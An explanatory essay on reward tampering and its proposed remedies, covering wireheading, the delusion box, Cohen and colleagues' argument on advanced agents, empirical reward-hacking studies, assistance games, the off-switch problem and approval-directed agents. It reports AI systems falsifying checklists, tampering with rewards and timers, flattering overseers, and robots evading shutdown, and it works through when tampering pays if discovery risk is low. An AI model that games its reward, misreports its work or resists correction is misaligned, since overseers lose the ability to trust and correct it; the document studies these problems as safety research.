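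A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove one exists, since an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The circles can also represent human decisions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points to work that treats such a decision as something an agent may have a control incentive over.

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid as their example. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong, with +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the values itself. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, these are the rewards at each step once the objects are in place:

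| What the agent does | Reward it receives | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Visits the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Makes both kinds worth +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |

An ordinary reward-maximising agent that plans perfectly will tamper.

One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function to give more reward later. But if the agent foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the old one. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if it would always keep its current function. This agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects the diamond.

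The remedy assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption can fail if, for example, others can read the function, because the agent may then want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues still prefer to remove the incentive to tamper rather than lock the reward process away, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. Bostrom's proposed guarded store of reward tokens has the same weakness.

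### Wireheading and the delusion box

Wireheading is an older name for tampering with one's own reward. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. As Everitt and colleagues recount, the rats quickly became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner that no real computer could run. According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on that channel to train it.

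In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of ideal agent would deceive themselves if they could. Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At first it passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal it observes | Yes, to show the maximum reward at every step |
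| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged from its observations | Yes, to show itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations perfectly predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about the world | Not consistently, because the box hides what it has yet to learn |

The agents have to discover that the box exists. Ring and Orseau show that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box, at the latest, once its confidence that it exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward the agent expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher r delays the switch but does not prevent it. An agent that expects 0.5 needs to be about 67% sure, and one that expects 0.9 about 91% sure.

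The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them to the world. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to replace the reward, so it can still see everything else. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason.

An agent with a permanent supply of maximum reward has nothing left to gain, but it can lose that supply if something in the world can alter its code. Ring and Orseau argue that, under certain conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. People who might reprogram it would then be a threat to it.

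Ring and Orseau (2011) suggest that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for general AI. But its objective does not mention people, so an agent that sees the world accurately might still do nothing useful for them. Their argument is also partly informal and concerns ideal agents, whereas real systems may never find or understand a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations.

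In 2012, Hibbard proposed calculating an agent's reward from its model of the world instead of its raw observations. If the assistant knows that the user was unhappy with a report, changing the stored rating won't change that belief, so the assistant gains no reward by doing it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could gain reward by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets.

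### Would an advanced agent intervene in its own reward?

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover on its own that it has an incentive to tamper with its reward. The agent has to learn from experience what leads to reward. As long as nobody has interfered with the ratings, the number it receives has always matched what the overseer approved, so its observations fit the hypothesis that reward is the overseer's approval and the hypothesis that reward is the number itself equally well. More data from untampered ratings can't distinguish the two, but the agent can test them by changing the number once and seeing what happens.

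The argument has several premises, and each is open to objection:

1. *The agent considers both explanations.* A simple system may never form any idea of where its reward comes from. The argument applies only to agents that are at least as good as people at thinking of explanations.
2. *It sees the value of finding out, and acts on it.* An agent that cares only about its next reward has little use for what a test would teach it. Cohen, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, asks whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid the assumptions, and a short horizon is one way to try.
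3. *It has no strong prior leaning towards the explanation its designers intended.* Training or design might supply such a leaning, much as people assume without testing it that an exam mark is about the exam. But past rewards can't supply it, because they support both explanations.
4. *Testing is cheap.* Suppose the assistant normally gets an 8 and thinks there is a 10% chance that only the stored number counts. Changing one entry to a 10 costs it at most that evening's 8. If the trick works, it gains 2 points every evening, or 730 over a year, so the test is worth about 73 points on average. The obvious objection is that someone may notice. If discovery means being switched off for the year, the assistant loses 2,920 points, and the test is worthwhile only if the risk of discovery is below about 2%. An advanced agent could wait for such a moment.
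5. *Some course of action would give it lasting control of the reward.* This may be false of a system with very few possible actions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* grants this, but notes that internet access could open up many complex actions to an advanced AI.
6. *The agent would probably win a contest with people over that control.* Towards AI compares playing against it to playing Go against AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. But Go has fixed rules and equal sides, whereas people can set up defences in advance, use other AI systems or decide not to build the agent.

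According to the University of Oxford, Cohen and colleagues conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. The conclusion is drastic because the agent can always make its control of the reward a little more secure, as with the button on the wall. An article republished by The Decoder states that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

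The ambiguity in the data is the strongest part of the argument because it does not depend on the agent being hostile or badly built. The later premises are less certain, and the argument fails if any of them is false. It also assumes that the agent plans to get reward, a point raised in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

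### From flattery to tampering

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* that language models can move from mild gaming to tampering. They trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, beginning with flattery and progressing to falsifying a checklist. They then gave the models a chance to alter their own reward, which they had not trained them to do.

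A few did, at a rate that Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) put below 1% in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They note that the behaviour survived both harmlessness training and retraining on examples without gaming. But the training was artificial, and it is unclear whether the same would happen under ordinary conditions. They rate this evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", a judgment of its quality and direction, not an estimate of probability.

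McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated much of the experiment on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that already had safety training. They ran the series of tasks three times with each of two methods. The standard method gave the model one attempt at each problem, and the model never tampered with its reward. Two of those three runs ended early because the model had not learned to cheat enough to continue. The other method let the model see its score, reflect and try again while generating training examples. With this method, the model tampered in two of the three runs, though very rarely.

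Reflection had a much larger effect on the checklist task, where a model gets a high score by making unfinished work look finished. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts. When it could reflect and retry, it did so in 2% of trials without any extra training, and the rate among the other models tested was as high as 97%. Falsifying a record that the scoring relies on is close to input tampering. None of the models altered the reward itself through reflection alone.

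Models could get a high score on these tasks only by cheating, so the experiments show what models can learn under that condition. They provide little evidence about how often models would cheat if they could also score well by doing good work.

### Alignment tampering

A system can also affect its reward by influencing the data its reward model learns from. In standard preference training, people compare answers the system itself wrote, so its habits determine what they can choose from. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can reinforce a bias that those people do not share.

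Suppose an assistant's best answers all happen to recommend one brand of shoes, while its answers without the brand are poor. People choose the better answers, but the reward model has no data showing whether they liked the advice or the brand, so training strengthens both.

Hahm and colleagues built a model with this kind of link, using frequent mentions of "AI" as a harmless stand-in for a bias. GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the comparisons, the preferred answer had the bias and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. In a check with human judges, the corresponding figures were 36% and 1.3%.

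When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the bias 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its choices preferred the biased answer in 77% of such pairs. Training against that reward model raised the share of biased answers from 19% to nearly 100%. Hahm and colleagues also tested nine more worrying biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation. All nine became more common when a reward model picked the best of several answers.

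The effect depends on the link between bias and quality. The table shows how often the chosen answer was biased when the reward model had only one answer and when it picked from 16.

| Link between bias and quality | One answer | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, on all prompts | 45% | 97% |
| Weak | 11% | 33% |
| Negligible | – | No increase |

Four outside reward models with no preference for the bias also made it more common, because they too picked the better answers, and the bias tended to accompany quality. Part of the effect therefore comes from ordinary selection for better answers. But corrupted preference data can do harm by itself. When Hahm and colleagues used their corrupted data to train two models in which bias was not linked to answer quality, the bias rate rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. In a separate test, mixing just 5% of biased comparisons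 into ordinary data made biased answers more common.

They collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model over several rounds, which eventually slowed the growth of the bias, but the answers also improved less. They also tried two reward models designed to resist reward hacking, which limited the bias to 59% and 67% of answers, again with smaller gains in quality. Their test for spotting affected prompts had a false-positive rate of 56%.

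Despite the name, this differs from the usual reward tampering because the model does not alter the reward process to get a higher score, and it need not detect that it is in training. Hahm and colleagues built in the link between bias and quality, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise naturally in standard training.

### How often current models tamper

No reliable overall rate of tampering exists for the models of 2025 and 2026. Most benchmarks measure reward hacking in general, which also covers finding leaked answers or writing code that passes only the visible tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against combining these behaviours into one rate. It also recommends reporting whether a model had access to the tests or scoring code, since a model without access will rarely tamper.

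*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies exploits by what the model acts on. Flattery and padding exploit surface features of an answer. Rewriting tests, altering logs and tampering with reward are at a different level, where the model changes the environment people use to supervise it.

The general figures do give an upper limit on tampering, because it can't be more common than all exploits together. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GPT-4o's rate was 0.9%, mostly from using leaked answers and exploiting how the grader read its output. The acts closest to tampering came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1, which tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder versions. These limits apply only to the benchmark's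 tasks, and newer models may behave differently.

*EvalSafetyGap* cites reports from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that models manipulated the timer measuring their performance. These individual cases show that capable models sometimes tamper without special training to do so, but not how often.

It is also unclear whether reward hacking is declining. *EvilGenie* (2025) found it in all three commercial coding agents it tested, though the rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. The paper could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

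One of the puzzles that Çağatan and Zhao converted into text comes closer to measuring input tampering. The agent has to water tomatoes, but it can also go to a spot that makes every tomato look watered. A hidden score counts only the tomatoes that were really watered. GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4. GPT-4.1-mini got 10.7 and 3.6, while an instruction-following version of Qwen3-235B got 5.0 on both. The highest possible observed reward was about 55, so even the models with a gap were far from fully exploiting the trick. As in the other puzzles, the gap may be partly due to the models misunderstanding the goal.

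## Treating approval as evidence about what people want

An assistant that changes a stored rating from 6 to 9 learns nothing about whether the user liked its report. That doesn't matter if its goal is a high rating, but if its goal is to give the user what they want, and it uses ratings only to find out what that is, a rating it wrote itself is useless.

Several proposals build on this difference. They assume that people's wishes exist independently of any approval signal. The system's goal is to satisfy those wishes, but it is uncertain what they are.

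### Tea or coffee

Suppose an assistant is about to bring a drink to a user who is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Tea is worth 10 if the user wants tea, coffee is worth 6 if the user wants coffee, and the wrong drink is worth 0. The assistant can ask one of three questions. A neutral question gets an honest answer. A leading question ("You'd like tea, wouldn't you?") makes everyone say "tea". A gently leading question makes half of those who want coffee say "tea".

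| Question | Chance of hearing "tea" | Expected value if the stated answer is the goal | Expected value if the answer is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| Gently leading | 75% | 9 | 6.5 |
| Leading | 100% | 10 | 5 |

When the stated answer is the goal, serving tea to anyone who said "tea" earns 10, so pressure pays. When the answer is evidence, the assistant has to ask how likely a tea drinker and a coffee drinker were to give it. Both say "tea" to the leading question, so the probability that the user wants tea is

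(1 × 0.5)/(1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

which is where it started. The assistant can do no better than bring tea and be right half the time.

This works only if the assistant knows that coffee drinkers give in to leading questions. If it predicts that the leading question will always get "tea" but still treats every answer as honest, it will again expect 10.

### Value learning

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent, in words quoted by the reference page *Value learning*, "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

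Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

where h is a possible history of actions and observations, and U is a possible utility function. The agent judges each future by the utility functions it would then consider likely. *Value learners and wireheading* motivates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at work or at home. If the drone judged every future by its present uncertainty, it would see no point in finding out where the customer was.

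But an agent that judges futures by its later beliefs can have an incentive to choose what it will come to believe. A badly designed drone might prefer to "learn" that the customer is at the nearer address. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied when this incentive arises. Dewey's scheme depends entirely on P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence, which the designers have to supply.

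Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to reward, with an agent that treats its reward as evidence of an unknown utility function. They prove that this alone leaves the agent with as much reason to tamper with its reward as an ordinary reinforcement learner has.

In one example, a chess-playing agent thinks it two-thirds likely that losing is worth −1 and one-third likely that it is worth +1. Losing without tampering with its sensor therefore has an expected value of −1/3, worse than the 0 from staying in a neutral position. But if the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show a reward of 1, the reading fits only the utility function that assigns +1 to losing. The agent becomes certain of that function and so values the loss at 1.

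Everitt and Hutter's remedy lets the agent take an action only if the reward it expects to observe afterward agrees with the reward it would expect from its beliefs about the utility function. For example, if the assistant predicts that a leading question will get "tea" every time, but its beliefs about the user's wishes imply "tea" only half the time, it can't ask that question. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where seeing milk should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not.

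With this restriction, the agent judges an action by what it currently believes about the utility function, so it gains nothing by faking evidence. In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with a falsified reward. The restricted agent followed the utilities it had inferred, and under most settings it could choose only states whose rewards were not falsified. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. Designers also have to make the two predictions agree whenever the sensor reports the true reward, which remains an open problem for realistic systems.

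### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives general conditions for a system that learns a reward function while optimizing for it. Let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function R after history h.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

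P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ, each a complete account of how the world responds to the agent. The right reward function then depends only on which world the agent is in, and its history matters only as evidence about that.

The process is *unriggable* if the agent can't shift what it expects to learn, meaning that at any point, the average of the reward functions it might end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. If the assistant takes the stated answer as its goal, the process fails this test, because asking the leading question changes the average from half tea and half coffee to all tea.

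Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent can choose which evidence to collect, but its beliefs about the world, averaged over everything it might find, always equal the beliefs it started with. If the reward function depends only on the world, the agent's choice of evidence can't change the average reward function either.

The reverse isn't always true. Suppose the assistant can toss a coin instead of asking, and counts the result as the user's answer. The average is still half tea and half coffee, so the process is unriggable. The assistant expects 8 either way, but with the coin the user gets the right drink only half the time, worth 4 on average. Armstrong and colleagues give a worse example, in which a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and gives it the goal of that side winning. If the agent can swap the two goals before the toss, so that it aims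 for its own side to lose, each goal still has a probability of one half. It will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, an unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. The agent then acts as if it were learning a fact about the world, though that fact may not be the one its designers had in mind.

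They also trained small agents on a grid where a child asks its parents which career to pursue. Taking the money scores 10 for a banker, taking a stethoscope scores 1 for a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the riggable agent never asked. It stayed undecided and took the money, expecting 4.9, although its score under the correct reward function was −0.1. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it went to ask the mother even though it could already predict her answer, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9.

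Their fix is to define the goal by a counterfactual. An agent told to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if designers instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had they never switched it on. Similarly, the assistant could aim to serve the preference the user would have stated if asked a neutral question. The designers have to define the counterfactual precisely in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

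### Assistance games

People can teach as well as answer questions, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes teaching part of the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. A robot that watches someone in the morning may infer that they want coffee. Its designers want the robot's goal to be for that person to get coffee, not for the robot to get coffee itself.

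They therefore define a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's and robot's actions a_H and a_R, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot assigns a probability to each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching the human.

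Because both players gain when the robot learns, the human may do better by teaching it than by doing the task as they would alone. In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.04, a robot that takes this as a sign that the two items have similar values makes 50 of each, worth 50.

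*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that Stuart Russell, who helped develop these games, argued in 2019 that they could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. The appeal is clearest in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, in which a robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch the robot off.

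Suppose an assistant is considering canceling a user's subscription. It estimates a 60% chance that canceling is worth +10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Canceling is then worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the user knows which case is true, letting them decide is worth 6 on average, because they will block the cancellation when it would hurt them. The assistant's own objective therefore gives it a reason to leave the off-switch working.

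But users make mistakes. If this user decides wrongly one time in five, the assistant should defer only while it is less than 80% sure that cancelling is right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

### Fully updated deference

A system becomes less uncertain as it learns. Once the assistant is 95% sure about the subscription, it expects 9 from going ahead and 7.5 from deferring. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, call this the problem of fully updated deference. A system that has learned everything it thinks people can teach it has no further reason to let them correct it. *The Veto Variable* notes that if a robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may even disable the switch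 before learning and deciding what to do.

Defenders reply that a system which knows what people want would do no harm by ignoring their mistakes, and that no rational agent could defer forever to people it knew to be wrong. This is a good reply if the system's confidence is justified, but a system can be confident and dangerously mistaken if none of the possibilities it considers is the true one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because it is unsure only about the colour, it may listen carefully to what people say about that and ignore everything else they say.

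In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of robots, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. A faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe action's 1, so nothing it learns about θ will stop it, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the result is −50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5 points, which is more than all the other cases can add.

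If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions, people can get an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid receiving the instruction if it finds a way to. Carey would rather rely on one small, verified shutdown module than on getting every part of the robot's beliefs right. Designers can do both, and an off-switch that doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs is most useful when those beliefs are wrong.

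### Reading behaviour

The link between behaviour and wishes is also easy to get wrong. Someone who orders coffee every day may like coffee and choose well, or dislike it and choose badly. *The Veto Variable* points out that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rational they are, so designers have to assume something about one of them.

A poor assumption can leave people unable to correct a robot. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two block structures. For the structure the person wants, the only sensible next move is to place a block at the side. For the other, a side block and a top block are equally good. Suppose the robot gives the wanted structure a probability of 25%. If it assumes that the person builds as if alone, a side block raises this only to

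2 × 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4

so the robot goes on to build the other structure. A top block would also lead it to the other structure, which leaves the person with no way to prevent the mistake.

If the robot instead assumes that the person chooses moves to teach it, the side block settles the question. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works in one step for a class of games in which people can signal each goal with a distinct action. Other researchers have worried that such a robot will make mistakes with people who aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fisac answer that even then the robot responds more to what people do, which gives those people more control.

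### Wishes that don't exist yet

All of this assumes that the user already has a wish for the system to discover, but a user may have no preference between tea and coffee until someone asks. If "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?" creates a real desire for tea, serving tea is worth 10, and the leading question is again the best choice, even for an assistant designed only to satisfy real wishes. Carroll and colleagues studied this problem of changing preferences, and treating approval as evidence doesn't solve it.

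*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends assistance games to people with incomplete preferences, who can't rank some pairs of options. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed θ with a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can change during a conversation. A user might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals the assistant satisfies. Letting goals change is more realistic, but it would give a perfect optimiser a reason to steer the user towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

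### Attempts with language models

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the player could see the intended design, which was one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's actions from 245 to 179 per house. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often inferred the mistake and removed the others.

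The Minecraft assistant was not a language model, but Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train one in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model that knew the task would judge the result. For a coding task, the judge could be a set of tests that the user never sees, which would reward the assistant for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. The assistant would no longer earn reward by fooling the user, but it might still earn reward by fooling a judge model, since that model's verdict is itself an approval signal.

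Ma and colleagues built a system that proposes possible goals during a conversation and ranks them. In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version matched or beat assistants that kept no such list, at a somewhat higher cost. A separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions shows that the system has more trouble proposing the right goal than recognizing it. When the right goal was among the candidates, the system's method of comparing them in pairs found it every time, while asking a model directly succeeded in 56% to 63% of cases. When the system had to come up with the candidates itself, it was right only a third of the time. Carey's faulty robot has the same weakness, because evidence can't lead a system to a possibility it never considers.

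*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has a language model calculate whether a question is worth asking. The model lists what the user might mean, simulates the answers, and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. In the drinks example, a neutral question raises the expected value from 5 to 8, so it is worth asking if the burden on the user is less than 3. If the user can easily send back the wrong drink, it may be better to bring tea and see how the user reacts.

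They tested this on simulated users with hidden cooking preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With a few example users in its prompt, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. These tests measured how well the assistant worked out what users wanted, not whether it would avoid swaying their answers. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the extra effort polishing an answer to their first interpretation.

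## Rating actions instead of outcomes

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano proposed an AI system that predicts how an overseer would rate each action it could take, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. This is a narrower task than working out what someone wants.

Christiano calls the system Arthur and the overseer Hugh. For every possible action, Arthur estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give if he thought about the action for a few hours, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The Tetris program that learned from its trainers' scores was a simple forerunner, since it chose moves the same way. But Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, because he never looks at most of the decisions. He can therefore oversee many systems at once, and Arthur's estimates can be based on Hugh having far more time for each decision than he could really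 spare.

Christiano kept the imagined thinking time short because someone who reflected for years might end up with different priorities, or become convinced they were living in a simulation. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions is close enough to ordinary life for Arthur to predict the result.

If Arthur has a system that can answer questions in plain language, it can estimate Hugh's rating of each action by asking what Hugh would say about it. If it can only learn from examples, Hugh has to supply ratings for it to generalise from. Christiano was less comfortable with the second approach and would not have wanted to use it where the stakes were high, though it is closer to how developers train AI today. In a later version, the system carries out most of its actions without review and sends a small random share to a person for scoring.

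### Why Arthur doesn't try to please Hugh

A system that aims for high ratings can get them by changing the person who gives them. Christiano argues that Arthur will make no effort to do this, because its choices depend on a different question. Suppose a flattering report would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but he always rates an honest report 0.1 higher than a flattering one.

| | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from Hugh after flattery |
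|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Flattering report | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A rating-seeking system compares the ratings it would actually receive. An honest report would get 0.6 from an unflattered Hugh, and a flattering report would get 0.7 from a flattered Hugh, so the system flatters him. Arthur compares the two reports within a column, holding Hugh's mood fixed. The honest report gets a higher rating in both columns, so Arthur sends it whatever mood it expects Hugh to be in.

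One critic asked what would happen if some argument could completely reverse Hugh's values. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to leaving him alone and 0 to showing him the argument, but would reverse those ratings after reading it. Neither action is then rated higher both before and after he reads it. If Arthur assigns probability p to showing Hugh the argument, the expected rating is 1 − p for leaving him alone and p for showing it to him. Arthur will manipulate Hugh by showing him the argument if p is above 0.5, so its prediction about itself can be self-fulfilling.

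Christiano agreed that it was hard to say what Arthur would do in such a case. He relied more on two other protections. The designers can make each action too small to contain a whole plan for taking control, and they can define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. The second idea resembles what researchers later called decoupled approval.

### What Hugh has to know

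Arthur's behaviour also depends on how Hugh rates actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying, so it crosses. This scheme favours the action most likely to be best, regardless of how bad a mistake would be.

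Christiano suggests two fixes. Hugh can make his ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be, or he can rate actions by what Arthur could have known. The table uses 0.995 as an example rating for staying put when the bridge would have held.

| How Hugh rates | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for staying | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | 0.99 | 0.01 | Crosses |
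| Safe crossing 1, staying 0.995, collapse 0 | 0.99 | 0.995 | Stays |
| 1 for the best action given what Arthur knows, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1 | Stays |

With the graded ratings, Arthur crosses only if it estimates the chance of collapse at below 0.5%. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both repairs, and that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking.

Hugh knew more than Arthur on the bridge, but the problem is more serious when Hugh knows less. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and Arthur has seen a clue that makes box A 70% likely. If Hugh doesn't know about the clue, he would rate the boxes equally, and Arthur would have no reason to use it.

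Christiano's follow-up, *Abstract approval-direction*, uses a similar pair of boxes to argue that Hugh needs to know everything the AI, Arthur, knows "and nothing more". Hugh has to work out which box is the better bet, given Arthur's evidence and the time Arthur has to think, but he doesn't have to find out where the diamond is. Specifying a good outcome is much harder, because it could mean judging billions of years of the future.

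This is why supporters say that an overseer only slightly more capable than the agent may be enough. The claim depends on Hugh having access to Arthur's knowledge. If Arthur is a large neural network that has learned a pattern nobody can describe, Hugh won't be able to identify the pattern just by being slightly more capable.

### Does it fail gently?

Christiano expects mistakes in approval to do less harm than mistakes in a goal. If the human overseer is apathetic and would rate actions carelessly, the AI will do sloppy work, and people will soon notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people would correct it. An approval-directed system with strong instructions to switch off will do so if it predicts that the overseer would approve, even if it believes it could be more useful by staying on.

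The format of the feedback can't provide this safety by itself. Critics of training on action ratings point out that any set of ratings can be turned into ordinary rewards that favour the same behaviour. If M(s, a) is the rating for action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows, the equivalent reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest rating available in s′)

Suppose Hugh rates sending an email at 0.8, he also rates the best action after it at 0.8, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward for the email is 0.8 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.08. A learner that plans ahead adds back the discounted value of what comes next, 0.72, so it values the email at 0.8 again.

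If Hugh rates actions purely by how many berries they will eventually bring in, Arthur will learn to gather land and machinery, just like a system rewarded for berries. A defender of action ratings replied that a person who saw the system start to take over the world for berries would disapprove, and it would stop. On this view, action ratings help because people judge a proposed action more sensibly than they write a reward function. This is plausible for actions people understand, but the ratings give little protection against a dangerous action that looks ordinary.

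Choosing the highest-rated action makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose that one possible action in a million has a description so persuasive that Hugh would wrongly rate it above everything else. If Arthur considers ten actions, the chance of including at least one such action is about 0.001%. If it considers ten million, the chance is over 99.99%. This is the same over-optimisation problem that reward models have, with Hugh's judgment as the proxy. Christiano acknowledges in *Abstract approval-direction* that, when people view actions to rate them, a system may optimise those actions so that merely looking at them distorts a person's judgment.

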